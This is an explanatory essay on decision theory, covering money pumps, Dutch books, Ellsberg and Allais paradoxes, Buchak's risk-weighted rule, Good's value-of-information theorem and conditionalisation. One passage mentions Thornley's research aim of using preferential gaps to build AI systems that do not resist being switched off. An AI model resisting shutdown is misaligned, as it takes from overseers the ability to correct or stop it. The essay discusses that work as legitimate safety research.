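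The theorems therefore do not identify the process behind the choices, which may be calculation or habit. Some theorists reply that having a certain credence simply means having the corresponding preferences. They then need to explain why this description is more useful than its rivals.

Another problem with Savage's theorem is that it requires preferences among acts that nobody could perform. For each outcome, there must be an act that produces it in every state. If one outcome is total bliss for everyone, the agent has to consider an act that brings it about even in a state where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

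Schwarz offers a more direct argument, based on Jeffrey's theory. On this theory, how much someone wants a proposition to be true is an average of how much she wants each way it could be true, weighted by her credences. An act's expected utility is this average, so following the rule just means doing what she most wants to do. But people who dislike risk can reject the averaging. Defenders of the rule still have to explain why preferences that violate the axioms are irrational.

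### Money pumps

One explanation is that such preferences can make an agent use up resources and gain nothing. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will drive in a circle, wasting time and energy. Omohundro considers this a stronger argument than a list of axioms, because the waste harms the agent whether or not it accepts any axiom.

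A driver who plans ahead can avoid the waste. Suppose he has petrol for three trips, and once he decides to stay somewhere, he stays for good. If he reached Berkeley with petrol for one more trip, he would drive on to Palo Alto. He can foresee this in San Francisco, so his choice there is between San Francisco and Palo Alto, and he stays because he prefers San Francisco. He therefore makes only one trip, to a city he prefers to the one he left.

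The philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that foresight doesn't protect the driver from a better-designed series of offers. The driver lives in Palo Alto and knows in advance that a trader will make up to three offers. If he accepts one, the series ends. If he refuses all three, he stays in Palo Alto and pays nothing.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses, he expects to end up in | His choice |
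|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Palo Alto, $1 poorer | Berkeley | accept |
| 2 | Berkeley | San Francisco | accept |
| 3 | San Francisco | Palo Alto | accept |

He works backwards from the third offer, which he would accept. Refusing the second would therefore leave him in San Francisco, and he prefers Berkeley, so he would accept the second too. Refusing the first would then leave him in Berkeley, and he prefers Palo Alto even when he is $1 poorer. So he accepts the first offer and pays $1 to stay in Palo Alto, though he could have stayed there for nothing.

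An earlier pump, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, relied on a trader who keeps making offers. Gustafsson objects that pumps with repeated offers require the agent to trust his own future rationality even after he has made an irrational choice. The argument above doesn't need that assumption, because each choice the agent predicts he will make would end the dealing. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) had already used this feature to weaken the argument's assumptions.

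The argument also assumes that the driver judges each offer only by what he can still get, regardless of plans he made earlier. Gustafsson further assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, because being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting such a trader. This is reasonable for a standard of rationality, but an engineer estimating the cost of a circular preference would also need to know how often such offers occur.

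Gustafsson constructs money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only "almost a money-pump argument". Omohundro described the overall result as a theorem that an agent with no such weaknesses must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He thinks one assumption behind the completeness pump is probably false.

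### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Suppose a woman with an army post has no preference between it and the priesthood, and a pay difference of $2,000 either way wouldn't give her one. She might leave the army for the priesthood, then return to the same army post at $1,000 less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

This is a weak pump, because she might equally well remain a priest. Gustafsson also argues that she should refuse the first swap as a precaution, since it could leave her with something worse than her present post and can't lead to anything she prefers to it. He then designs a series of offers that exploits this caution. As before, accepting an offer ends the series:

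1. Stay in the army for $1,000 less.
2. Stay in the army for $2,000 less.
3. Become a priest.
4. Become a priest on $1,000 less than in the third offer.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps her army post at full pay. At the fourth offer, she might choose either way. Refusing the third therefore risks the lower-paid priesthood and can't lead to anything she prefers to the better-paid one, so she would accept the third as a precaution. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the army at $2,000 less and the better-paid priesthood, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a $2,000 cut and can't lead to anything she prefers to a $1,000 cut, so she accepts it and loses $1,000.

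She can avoid the loss by remembering what she turned down. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule under which an agent may follow any plan that is acceptable now, unless it is worse than an option the agent turned down earlier. The woman may keep her post or become a priest at full pay. The rule forbids either career at lower pay, because she could have had the same career at full pay. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never settle on a plan that is worse, by their own preferences, than another they could have followed. He extends the result to uncertain choices under further conditions, such as preferences that stay the same over time.

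Gustafsson rejects this use of memory. Once the woman has become a priest, the full-pay army post is gone, and he regards it as a sunk cost that shouldn't affect her next choice. But Petersen's agent uses the past only to choose between options when she prefers neither, so she never acts against her preferences. If the objection to gaps is that they lead to sure losses, Petersen's agent meets it by using her memory to avoid them. Gustafsson has to rely instead on the separate principle that unavailable options are irrelevant.

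*Why Not Subagents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, claims that an agent which avoids such losses must be maximising a utility function. A reply points out that they consider only one rule for agents with gaps: refuse any trade that looks worse on at least one of the agent's utility functions. A soldier who follows this rule would refuse to become a priest even if she could then return to the army on higher pay. Petersen's rule does not allow her to stay in the army on her old pay, because an available plan leads to the same career with a raise.

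In a discussion of Petersen's paper, Wentworth objects that once Petersen's agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that this is true of a single course of action but not of what the agent would do in other choices. Suppose someone could choose either a better-paid army post or the priesthood. If she were indifferent between them, adding a raise to the priesthood would make her certain to choose it. If she had a preferential gap, meaning that she neither preferred one option nor was indifferent, she might still choose the army. The difference matters to Thornley, who wants to use such gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Wentworth doubts that gaps would help if the agent's behaviour is fixed once it has picked a plan.

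Memory may not answer every objection to gaps in preferences. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* considers the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. It argues that any plausible theory that combines this principle with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity, which makes an agent vulnerable to a more serious kind of money pump.

### Dutch books and credences

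A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and it exploits an agent's credences rather than the preferences that money pumps exploit. Suppose the commuter has a credence of 0.7 that the fast road is clear and 0.4 that it is jammed. She considers 70p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the road is clear, and 40p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it is jammed. A bookmaker sells her both for £1.10. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses 10p either way. Even at 69p and 39p, when she thinks each ticket is worth more than its price, she loses 8p. If her credences added up to 0.9, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 90p and collect £1.

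If her credences obey the laws of probability, no combination of tickets traded at her fair prices can lose her money in every state. Each ticket has an expected gain of zero at those prices, and so does any combination of them, whereas a combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain.

The argument assumes that she values every penny equally and prices each ticket without regard to those she already holds. In practice, she might notice that she is about to pay £1.10 for a certain £1. The usual reply is that the bets reveal an inconsistency even if nobody exploits it, because she values the same thing at £1 when it is offered whole and at £1.10 when it is offered in two parts. Dutch books that use bets at different times concern how credences should change, which the fifth step covers.

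The argument also assumes that she will buy or sell each ticket at the same price. Someone who has little idea whether the road is clear might pay at most 60p for the first ticket and refuse to sell it for less than 90p. If she would pay at most 10p for the second and sell it for no less than 40p, no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. So the argument doesn't show that she must have one exact credence.

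### When the probabilities are unknown

Daniel Ellsberg's paradox of 1961 suggests that many people don't act on exact credences. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 on the colours shown:

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
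| 3 | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No credence in black fits both preferences. Preferring red to black implies a credence in black below 1/3. Yellow wins in both bet 3 and bet 4, so preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies a credence in black above 1/3.

The last column gives the values under maxmin expected utility, with winning worth 1 and losing 0. An agent who follows this rule considers every probability that fits her evidence, works out each option's expected utility under each of them, and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. She prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, as most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from tennis. A bettor may know that the players in one match are evenly matched but know nothing about the players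 in another. She should presumably give each player an even chance in both matches, but it seems reasonable to bet only on the one she knows about.

Suppose the commuter can say only that the fast road is clear with a probability between 0.6 and 1. At the midpoint, the fast road's expected utility is 0.8, which is higher than the slow road's 0.75. But its lowest expected utility is 0.6, so under maxmin she should take the slow road. Under the same rule, the donor who couldn't settle how bednets affect future generations should grant the wish, because the wish was worth 6 and the bednets' lowest value was −60.

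Such verdicts may be too pessimistic, because a single bad probability in the range decides them. A less extreme rule takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected utilities, with weight α on the highest. For the commuter, the fast road is then worth 0.6 + 0.4α, which exceeds 0.75 when α is above 0.375. She now has to choose both the weight and the range of probabilities to take seriously, neither of which the standard rule requires.

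### Allais and risk

In Allais's paradox, people depart from the rule even though they know the probabilities. Schwarz's version uses an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. The player first chooses between A and B, then, as a separate problem, between C and D.

| | Red (80) | Green (19) | Blue (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
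| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose B, since they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. They also choose C, which guarantees £1,000. If £0 has a utility of 0, then B has a higher expected utility than A only if

0.19 × U(£1,200) > 0.2 × U(£1,000)

C has a higher expected utility than D only if the opposite is true. The two problems differ only in what the red balls pay, and in each problem a red ball pays the same whichever option the player takes. Therefore, no assignment of utilities to the sums of money can justify choosing both B and C.

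Savage and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa concluded that these choices are irrational. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that they can be rational, because an agent may care more about what happens if things go badly. Her formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

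Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ of the next worst and so on, and P₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better. The agent starts from the utility she is sure of and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less.

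Suppose utility is proportional to money, with £1,000 worth 1, and r(p) = p². Then A is worth 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 and B is worth 0.19² × 1.2, or about 0.043. C is worth 1, and D is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.19² × 0.2, or about 0.987. The agent chooses B and C, as many people do. Under the ordinary rule, A is worth 0.2, B 0.228, C 1 and D 1.028, so she should choose B and D.

Buchak's rule distinguishes two reasons for avoiding a gamble. Suppose two coffee drinkers both prefer one cup to an even chance of none or two. One can't tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. An expected-utility theorist has to explain both choices by saying that the second cup adds less utility than the first, which is false of the drinker who enjoys both equally.

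Explaining all caution by diminishing utility also has odd consequences for large sums. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

We can't tell from the commuter's choice of road which rule she follows. We inferred her utility of 0.75 for arriving on time from her indifference between that and a 75% chance of arriving early. If she follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the same indifference gives a utility of 0.75² = 0.5625. The fast road is then worth 0.7² = 0.49, so she still takes the slow one. Only more complicated choices, such as Allais's, let us distinguish the two theories.

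Critics of Buchak's rule say it leads people to abandon their plans and sometimes to refuse free information. The first objection depends on whether people should keep to plans they no longer prefer.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can also accept the choice of B and C but deny that it violates the rule. A player who chooses D and draws the blue ball wins nothing after turning down a certain £1,000. If she minds that, her outcome is worse than the £0 she might get from B, where she had no safe alternative. If her utility is otherwise proportional to money, C has higher expected utility than D when the regret is as bad for her as losing more than £2,800. That is a large sum, and an analyst can then ask whether she would really pay so much to avoid the regret.

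Regret can't be the whole explanation. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz imagines that someone draws the ball after the player's death and secretly passes the money to her children. The player might still choose B and C because she dislikes taking avoidable risks. Schwarz would include the risk itself in the description of the outcome.

Schwarz also considers an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either child. It would be hard to call her irrational. If the outcomes include only who gets the treat, the coin toss has an expected utility halfway between those of the two direct gifts, so it can't be better than both. If the outcomes also include whether she allocated the treat fairly, her preference is consistent with maximising expected utility.

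As with transitivity, fuller descriptions could excuse any behaviour. Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only if some difference between them justifies preferring one to the other. Schwarz accepts that the rule alone excludes no behaviour, but replies that it becomes testable once we know something about an agent's beliefs and desires, as we do with a chess player who wants to win and can see the board.

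He admits a more serious drawback. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities by asking about lotteries between outcomes. If one outcome is "Abbie gets the treat, and not by chance", no lottery can have it as a prize. The mother's preferences then fit the rule, but the theorem no longer supports the rule, because its axioms require preferences among lotteries that she can't have.

Redescribing the outcomes also threatens the money-pump argument. The driver could say that he prefers Berkeley to "Palo Alto, after paying $1 to stay where I could have stayed for nothing". He would then refuse the first offer and keep his circular preferences among the cities. Gustafsson blocks this reply by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that rationality requires indifference here. The argument therefore works only if we already know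 which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about.

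## Updating the world model

In the fifth step, the agent uses what it has observed to revise its credences. The evidence may be the result of its last action or something it learns before the next one. Suppose the commuter can listen to a radio traffic announcer before she leaves home. If the fast road is jammed, he reports a jam with probability 0.8. If it is clear, he reports a jam by mistake with probability 0.1. Otherwise he reports a clear road. Before she turns on the radio, her credences in the four combinations are:

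| | He reports a jam | He reports a clear road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road jammed | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Road clear | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1 |

If he reports a jam, she can rule out everything in the "clear road" column. Jams make up 0.24 of the remaining 0.31, so her credence in a jam rises from 0.30 to 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77. If he reports a clear road, her credence that it is clear rises from 0.70 to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91.

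The rule she is following is conditionalisation. On learning E, the new credence in H is the old credence in H given E:

new Cr(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

The rule applies only if Cr(E) was above zero. Bayes' theorem gives the same quantity in terms of how well H predicts the evidence:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

Under the theorem, the updated credence depends on the starting credence. If the fast road were jammed on one morning in 20, the same jam report would raise her credence from 0.05 to only 0.30, because most jam reports would then be false alarms.

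Bayes' theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability and concerns the credences someone holds at a single time. Conditionalisation is a claim about how credences should change over time, so it needs a separate argument.

### What information is worth

After a jam report, the fast road is worth only 0.23, so the commuter takes the slow road for 0.75. After a clear report, the fast road is worth 0.91, so she takes it. Before she turns on the radio, her expected utility from listening and then choosing is therefore

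0.31 × 0.75 + 0.69 × 0.63/0.69 = 0.8625

Her expected utility is 0.75 without the radio and 0.8625 with it. The difference of 0.1125 is the value of the information, and she should listen if the disutility of listening is less than that. A perfectly reliable announcer would raise her expected utility to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, so no information about the road can be worth more than 0.175 to her.

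Information that changes her credences may still be worth nothing. Suppose a worse announcer reports a jam with probability 0.5 when there is one and 0.45 when there isn't. If he reported no jam, her credence in a clear road would rise to 0.72, still below the 0.75 at which the fast road becomes the better choice, so she would take the slow road whatever he said.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who follows the standard rules. Savage had already proved a version of this. Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s, in a note that was published decades after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

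The proof compares two quantities. Let e be anything the agent might learn, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of action a after learning e.

- Choosing now: maxₐ Σ Cr(e) × EU(a | e)
- Learning first: Σ Cr(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

An agent that learns e before choosing can take the best action for each e, while an agent that chooses now must take the same action whatever e turns out to be. For every e, the informed agent's action is at least as good as the uninformed agent's, so learning first is at least as good on average. It is strictly better unless a single action is best for every e with positive probability. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that only wants to maximise total income does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each US state as by imposing one regime on the whole country.

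### When free information does harm

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Learning costs no money, time or opportunities.
- Learning doesn't change the state of the world or how much the agent values the outcomes.
- The agent is certain that it will conditionalise on what it learns and then maximise expected utility.
- The things it might learn form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true and the agent will learn which.
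- Its preferences satisfy the independence axiom, and its credences are exact.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates the second assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He is sure it is dry because he has just lit it to check. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers to choose without first reading a plot summary, because it would reveal the villain and spoil the novel.

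Information can also do harm when somebody has predicted the agent's choice. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence about them, and puts $1 in that one. A friend who has seen the boxes hands you a note naming the one with the money, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you read the note, you will follow it and expect $0.90, which is less than the $1 you would expect without reading it, because the psychologist has put the money in the box you would then choose.

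Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for Jeffrey's version of expected utility, which uses the probability of each outcome given the act. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. On Jeffrey's version you take only the closed box, since doing so is evidence that it is full. Suppose you could look inside first, and the predictor took this into account. Whatever you saw, you would then take both boxes. Choosing to look is therefore evidence that the closed box is empty, so you would refuse to look.

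The last assumption in the list excludes the cautious players in Allais's paradox. With Schwarz's urn of 80 red, 19 green and 1 blue balls, many people prefer a certain £1,000 to option D, which pays £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Suppose a player follows Buchak's rule, with the same figures as before, and can ask whether the ball is red before she chooses. If it is red, both options pay £1,000. If it isn't, green has a 95% chance, so she values D at 0.95² × 1.2 = 1.083, compared with 1 for the certain £1,000, and chooses D. She therefore gets D's payoff whichever answer she hears. Before asking, she values D at only 0.987, so she would pay up to about £13 not to find out whether the ball is red.

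Ahmed and Salow use a similar case to argue that Good's theorem isn't the platitude it seems to be. Classical decision theorists can reply that a rule that makes people pay to avoid information must be wrong. Ahmed and Salow answer that evidence can mislead as well as inform, and that someone who gives extra weight to bad results may reasonably think the risk of being misled is too great. Whether the theorem or the player's preferences are at fault therefore depends on whether rationality requires independence, which was already in dispute.

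Inexact credences cause the same problem, as Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). In Ellsberg's urn, an agent who follows maxmin prefers betting on black or yellow, which has a 2/3 chance of winning, to betting on red or yellow, whose chance may be as low as 1/3. Suppose she can first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of black may be zero, so she would bet on red or yellow. Learning first therefore always gives her the same outcome as betting on red or yellow, the bet she now considers worse.

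Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample doesn't involve unusual preferences. An unmarked clock has one hand, which may point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She may bet that the number is odd, bet that it is even, or not bet. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if she wins.

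Without looking, she has a credence of 0.5 in odd and in even, so she refuses both bets. If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so her credence in even is 2/3. She buys the bet on even, which loses because 53 is odd. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand points, so looking is certain to cost her 60 cents.

If she knew that the glance left only 52, 53 and 54, she could infer that the hand is at 53. But Ahmed and Salow argue that she can't tell exactly what the glance has ruled out. For all she knows, the hand is at 52, in which case her evidence would have been that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't form a partition, and Good's proof doesn't apply.

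The example also requires her to spread her credence fairly evenly over the three positions. If she gave 80% to the true position and 10% to each neighbour, looking would help her. With suitably priced bets, the problem arises only if each neighbour gets more than 25%. Ahmed and Salow claim only that eyesight might work like this, and that a platitude shouldn't depend on whether it does. This objection doesn't apply to the commuter, because she can't mistake a report of a jam for a report of a clear road.

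They propose replacing the theorem with a weaker principle, that you should make your action depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. A commuter could set her satnav to choose the fast road if it is clear and the slow road otherwise, without ever learning whether the fast road was clear. This can't make her worse off by her present preferences, because she could also set it to choose the same road in both cases.

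### Updating inside Omohundro's formula

The commuter worked out the value of 0.8625 before she heard the report. If she adopts the policy "slow road after a jam report, fast road after a clear one", she can act on the report without revising a credence.

Omohundro's formula works this way, as the two-day example showed. After a jam report, it gives the fast road 0.07 and the slow road 0.31 × 0.75 = 0.2325. Dividing both by 0.31, the prior probability of the report, gives 0.23 and 0.75, as before.

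The reason is general. The prior probability of a sequence is a product:

P(past and future inputs | actions) = P(past inputs | past actions) × P(future inputs | past inputs, actions)

Nothing the agent does now can change what it has already observed, so the first factor is the same for every action it is considering. Dividing by it turns the prior into the updated probabilities and leaves the best action unchanged.

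An agent that could evaluate the whole formula would need the fifth step only for bookkeeping. Real agents gain more from it, because it lets them store their current credences instead of their entire history. But the equivalence also means that the prior determines how the agent will respond to any evidence, so a poor prior affects every later update.

### Why conditionalise?

The laws of probability constrain the commuter's credences before and after the report, but not how she moves from the old credences to the new ones. If she heard of a jam and moved to 0.6 instead of 0.77, her new credences could still add up to 1.

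One argument against doing so uses a Dutch book with bets at different times. Suppose she plans to move to 0.6 after a jam report, and a bookmaker knows this. He offers her the following trades, each at a price she considers fair when she makes it:

1. Before the report, he sells her a ticket for 77.4p that pays £1 if the road is jammed. If the announcer reports a clear road, the sale is cancelled and she gets her money back.
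2. Also before the report, he sells her a ticket for 5.4p that pays 17.4p if the announcer reports a jam.
3. If the announcer reports a jam, he buys back the first ticket for 60p.

After a jam report, she loses 17.4p on the first ticket and gains 12p on the second. After a clear report, she gets back the 77.4p she paid for the first ticket and loses the 5.4p she paid for the second. Either way, she is 5.4p poorer. If she planned to move to a credence above 0.774, he would instead buy the first ticket from her and sell it back at the higher price after a jam report. He would still sell her the second ticket, but its payout would be the difference between the first ticket's two prices, and he would charge 31% of that payout.

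David Lewis proved that any plan other than conditionalisation allows such a book, and Paul Teller published the proof in 1973. Skyrms (1993) adds the converse, that nobody can make such a book against an agent who conditionalises and whose credences obey the laws of probability.

The bookmaker has to know in advance how she will respond, so the argument concerns plans. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, points out that conclusions about what someone should actually do need further assumptions, such as that she must have a plan and stick to it. He also shows that the argument excludes fewer plans than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns, and gives 60% to Panama City, 20% to Pensacola and the rest to two towns outside Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalisation requires 75% for Panama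 City and 25% for Pensacola. Her plan instead permits either 80% and 20% or 70% and 30%, with a similar choice if the hurricane hit outside Florida. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from this plan, because the permitted responses average out at the figures conditionalisation requires.

Another worry is that the same kind of argument supports too much. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* notes that it can also defend the Reflection Principle, which requires people to defer to their own future credences. Under this principle, if I am certain that I will be 90% confident of something tomorrow, I should be 90% confident of it today. That is bad advice for someone who knows that after three drinks she will be confident of driving home safely. Anyone who defends conditionalisation with a Dutch book argument has to explain why that argument succeeds when the one for Reflection fails.

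Good's theorem suggests a different argument for conditionalisation. An agent that will face a decision after learning something can use its present credences to judge which updating plan would lead to the best choice. Conditionalisation always does at least as well as any other definite plan, and for some decisions it does better. If the commuter moved her credence in a jam to 0.6 after a jam report, it would do her no harm this morning, since she would still take the slow road. But if the slow road were worth only 0.3, she would take the fast road because she would think it worth 0.4, although it is worth only 0.23 by her earlier credences.

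Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, judge updating plans by accuracy instead of by their effect on later decisions. They assign credences an "epistemic utility", which depends on what the credences are and what the world is like. A common measure penalises a credence of c in a jam by (1 − c)² if the road is jammed and by c² if it is clear. By the commuter's credences before the report, a plan to adopt c after a jam report adds an expected penalty of

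0.24 × (1 − c)² + 0.07 × c²

This penalty is lowest, at 0.054, when c = 0.24/0.31, the credence that conditionalisation gives. It is 0.064 if she plans to move to 0.6. Greaves and Wallace prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only plan that maximises expected epistemic utility.

The main condition is that the measure is strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others. A penalty equal to the absolute distance from the truth fails this test. Under it, someone with a credence of 0.3 in a jam would expect to do better by moving to 0 before hearing any evidence, and the commuter should jump to 1 after a jam report. Excluding such measures seems reasonable, but the argument depends on the reasons for excluding them.

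The accuracy argument also assumes that the agent should maximise an expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that replacing this assumption with Buchak's rule leads to a different updating plan. The argument therefore won't persuade someone who rejects expected utility. The same entry describes an argument by Ray Briggs and Pettigrew that avoids the assumption. They prove that if an agent's plan departs from conditionalisation, another combination of prior and plan would have a higher total epistemic utility in every possible state of the world. To accept this argument, the agent only has to reject combinations that are certain to do worse than another.

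### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalisation applies when the agent becomes certain of something. Suppose static drowns out part of the broadcast, and the commuter ends up 80% confident that the announcer reported a jam and 20% confident that he reported a clear road. Richard Jeffrey's rule averages the credences she would have had in each case:

new Cr(H) = Σ new Cr(Eᵢ) × old Cr(H | Eᵢ)

Her credence in a jam is then 0.8 × 0.774 + 0.2 × 0.087, or about 0.64. If she had become certain of one of the reports, the rule would give the same result as conditionalisation.

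Jeffrey's rule requires that the experience change only her credences about what the announcer said, and not how likely she thinks a jam is given each report. If the static also made her suspect that the storm causing it had flooded the road, her old conditional credences would no longer be appropriate. The rule also doesn't determine how confident she should be about what she heard, so the 80% has to come from the experience itself.

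In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended Good's theorem to agents who use Jeffrey's rule, so free but uncertain information is also worth having under similar assumptions. The accuracy argument has proved harder to extend. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed that, among the credences that fit the new evidence, an agent should adopt those with the highest expected accuracy, calculated from its old credences. With squared penalties, this method gives a different rule from Jeffrey's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pettigrew later proved that the method doesn't give Jeffrey's rule with any strictly proper measure that adds up the scores of separate credences. Ben Levinstein considers the mismatch a reason to reject squared penalties, but it could equally be a reason to doubt Jeffrey's rule or Leitgeb and Pettigrew's method.

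### When the truth has no prior probability

If the agent gives a hypothesis a credence of zero, no amount of evidence can make the agent believe it, because Bayes' theorem updates a credence by multiplying it, which leaves zero at zero.

Suppose the commuter hears every evening whether the fast road was clear that morning. She considers only two models, initially equally likely in her view, in which the road is clear on either 50% or 90% of mornings. In fact the road is clear on 70% of mornings, independently from day to day. After 100 mornings, 70 of them clear, the data are about 1,260 times as probable under the 50% model as under the 90% model, so her credence in the 50% model is above 0.999.

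The statistician Robert Berk described this behaviour in general in 1966. When none of an agent's models is true, its credences concentrate, under fairly broad conditions, on the model or models closest to the truth. The relevant distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x))

where p(x) is the true probability of an observation and q(x) is the model's. The 50% and 90% models are both 20 percentage points from the truth, but their divergences are 0.08 and 0.15 (using natural logarithms). The 90% model does worse because it treats each jam as a rare event, and there are too many jams.

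Her error makes no difference when the slow road is worth 0.75, because taking it is the right choice anyway. If the slow road were worth 0.6, she would still take it every day, even though the fast road is really worth 0.7.

She would never discover the problem by conditionalising, because conditionalisation only compares her models with one another. If the 50% model were true, 70 or more clear mornings out of 100 would occur only about one time in 25,000. A statistician would notice this and look for a third model, but the procedure has no step for doing either.

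She could avoid this mistake by spreading her prior over every frequency from 0 to 100%. Her credences would then gather around 70%. But she would still be assuming that mornings are independent, which is false if jams come in runs. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that the theorems on convergence to the truth require a finite set of states and a prior that gives each a positive probability. An agent can satisfy the second condition only for the states it has thought of.

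### Small and large worlds

Savage wanted his theory applied only to small worlds. He explained the restriction with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), Binmore defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap. In a large world, you can't cross some bridges until you reach them.

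Binmore's case rests on his reading of Savage, in which an agent derives her prior from the credences she would hold later, the reverse of the usual account. She imagines every course that events might take and asks what she would believe after each one. Her first answers will probably contradict each other, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. A single prior can summarise them only once they are consistent, and Bayes' rule then merely lets her recover them without having to remember them all.

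If she has really done this, she has no reason to rethink whatever happens, because she has already considered it. In a large world she can't have done it. Binmore argues that when something happens whose implications she never explored, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may rationally end up with credences that differ from those conditionalisation would give. His examples are the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and modern physics, in which a photon might be in two places at once, a possibility nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider.

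Binmore doesn't object to Bayesian methods where similar priors have worked well in similar problems. These cases include the commuter on her usual roads and many statistical applications. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) takes the related view that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance. He thinks the analogy is sometimes convincing, but that another argument can be better.

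Binmore proposes that an agent use lower and upper probabilities just after a surprise. If her old credences don't cover an event, its lower probability is the credence of the largest covered event inside it, and its upper probability is the credence of the smallest covered event that contains it. In Ellsberg's urn, where she knows only the chance of red, yellow has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. She then evaluates bets by an average of the two. This gives her a basis for acting, but the range can be so wide that her evaluation depends mostly on which average she chooses.

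### Possibilities the agent never conceived

In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism" as a way to extend conditionalisation to new possibilities. Under their rule, when an agent becomes aware of something new, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. Suppose the commuter learns that the city sometimes closes the fast road completely, which had never occurred to her. If she gives a closure a credence of 0.1, the remaining 0.9 is divided in the old ratio of 7 to 3, so a clear road gets 0.63 and a jam gets 0.27.

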